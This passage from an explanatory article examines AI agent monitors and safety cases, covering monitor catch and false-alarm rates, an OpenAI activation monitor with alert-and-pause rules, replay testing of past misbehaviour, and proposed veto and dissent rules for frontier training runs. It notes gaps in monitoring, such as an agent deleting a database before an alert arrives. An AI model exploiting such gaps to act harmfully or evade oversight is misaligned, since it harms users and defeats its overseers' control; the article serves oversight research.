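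| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | −30.6% |

In the third row, the monitor stopped successful runs more than five times as often as intended. Liang and colleagues say that the 5% target is not guaranteed when the tasks change, so a monitor's error rates, like the agent's, need testing under the conditions of use.

The monitor also missed most failures on the Verified tasks, catching 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version built on a different small model caught 35 of Luna's 69 failures on the Pro tasks. A monitor that catches few failures can still save money, since even a few early stops can pay for a cheap monitor. Claude Opus 5 was better at telling failing runs from successful ones, but using it as the monitor raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

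Catching 5% of failures would improve safety only slightly, reducing a failure probability of 0.001 to 0.00095. False alarms are also a bigger problem when failures are rare. More than a quarter of the unmonitored runs in these experiments failed. If only 1 in 1,000 runs would fail, and a monitor catches half of those failures but wrongly stops 5% of successful runs, only about 1% of the runs it stops would have failed.

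Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI uses to catch harmful actions. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It could end an attack that takes days, but an agent can delete a database long before the alert arrives.

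OpenAI tested another monitor, which can pause an agent's session, by replaying situations where a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. Replaying old incidents is a sensible way to test a fix, but it doesn't show how many new kinds of failure the monitor would catch.

### Safety cases for training runs

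Many industries combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the walking robot could state the tested failure probability and give evidence for each of the six conditions under which it applies in the warehouse.

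In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Detailed press accounts of the guidelines mention no maximum failure probability as a condition for continuing a run. They describe evidence about training, containment and monitoring, together with rules about who can stop the run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, lists the main ones:

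- A team member who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it.
- The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- The company has a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

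The Indian Express notes that these guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

OpenAI has also proposed numerical thresholds for the whole industry, but they apply to capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models exceed a set level. The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Two models with the same perplexity could also have very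 different failure probabilities.

The lack of a failure threshold is understandable, because nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might cause serious harm, and the worst ones would need very low thresholds. Some narrower claims in a safety case could still have numerical limits. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, monitors should catch a high share of known kinds of misaligned action. If a monitor caught all of 299 independent, representative examples, a developer could show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such actions.
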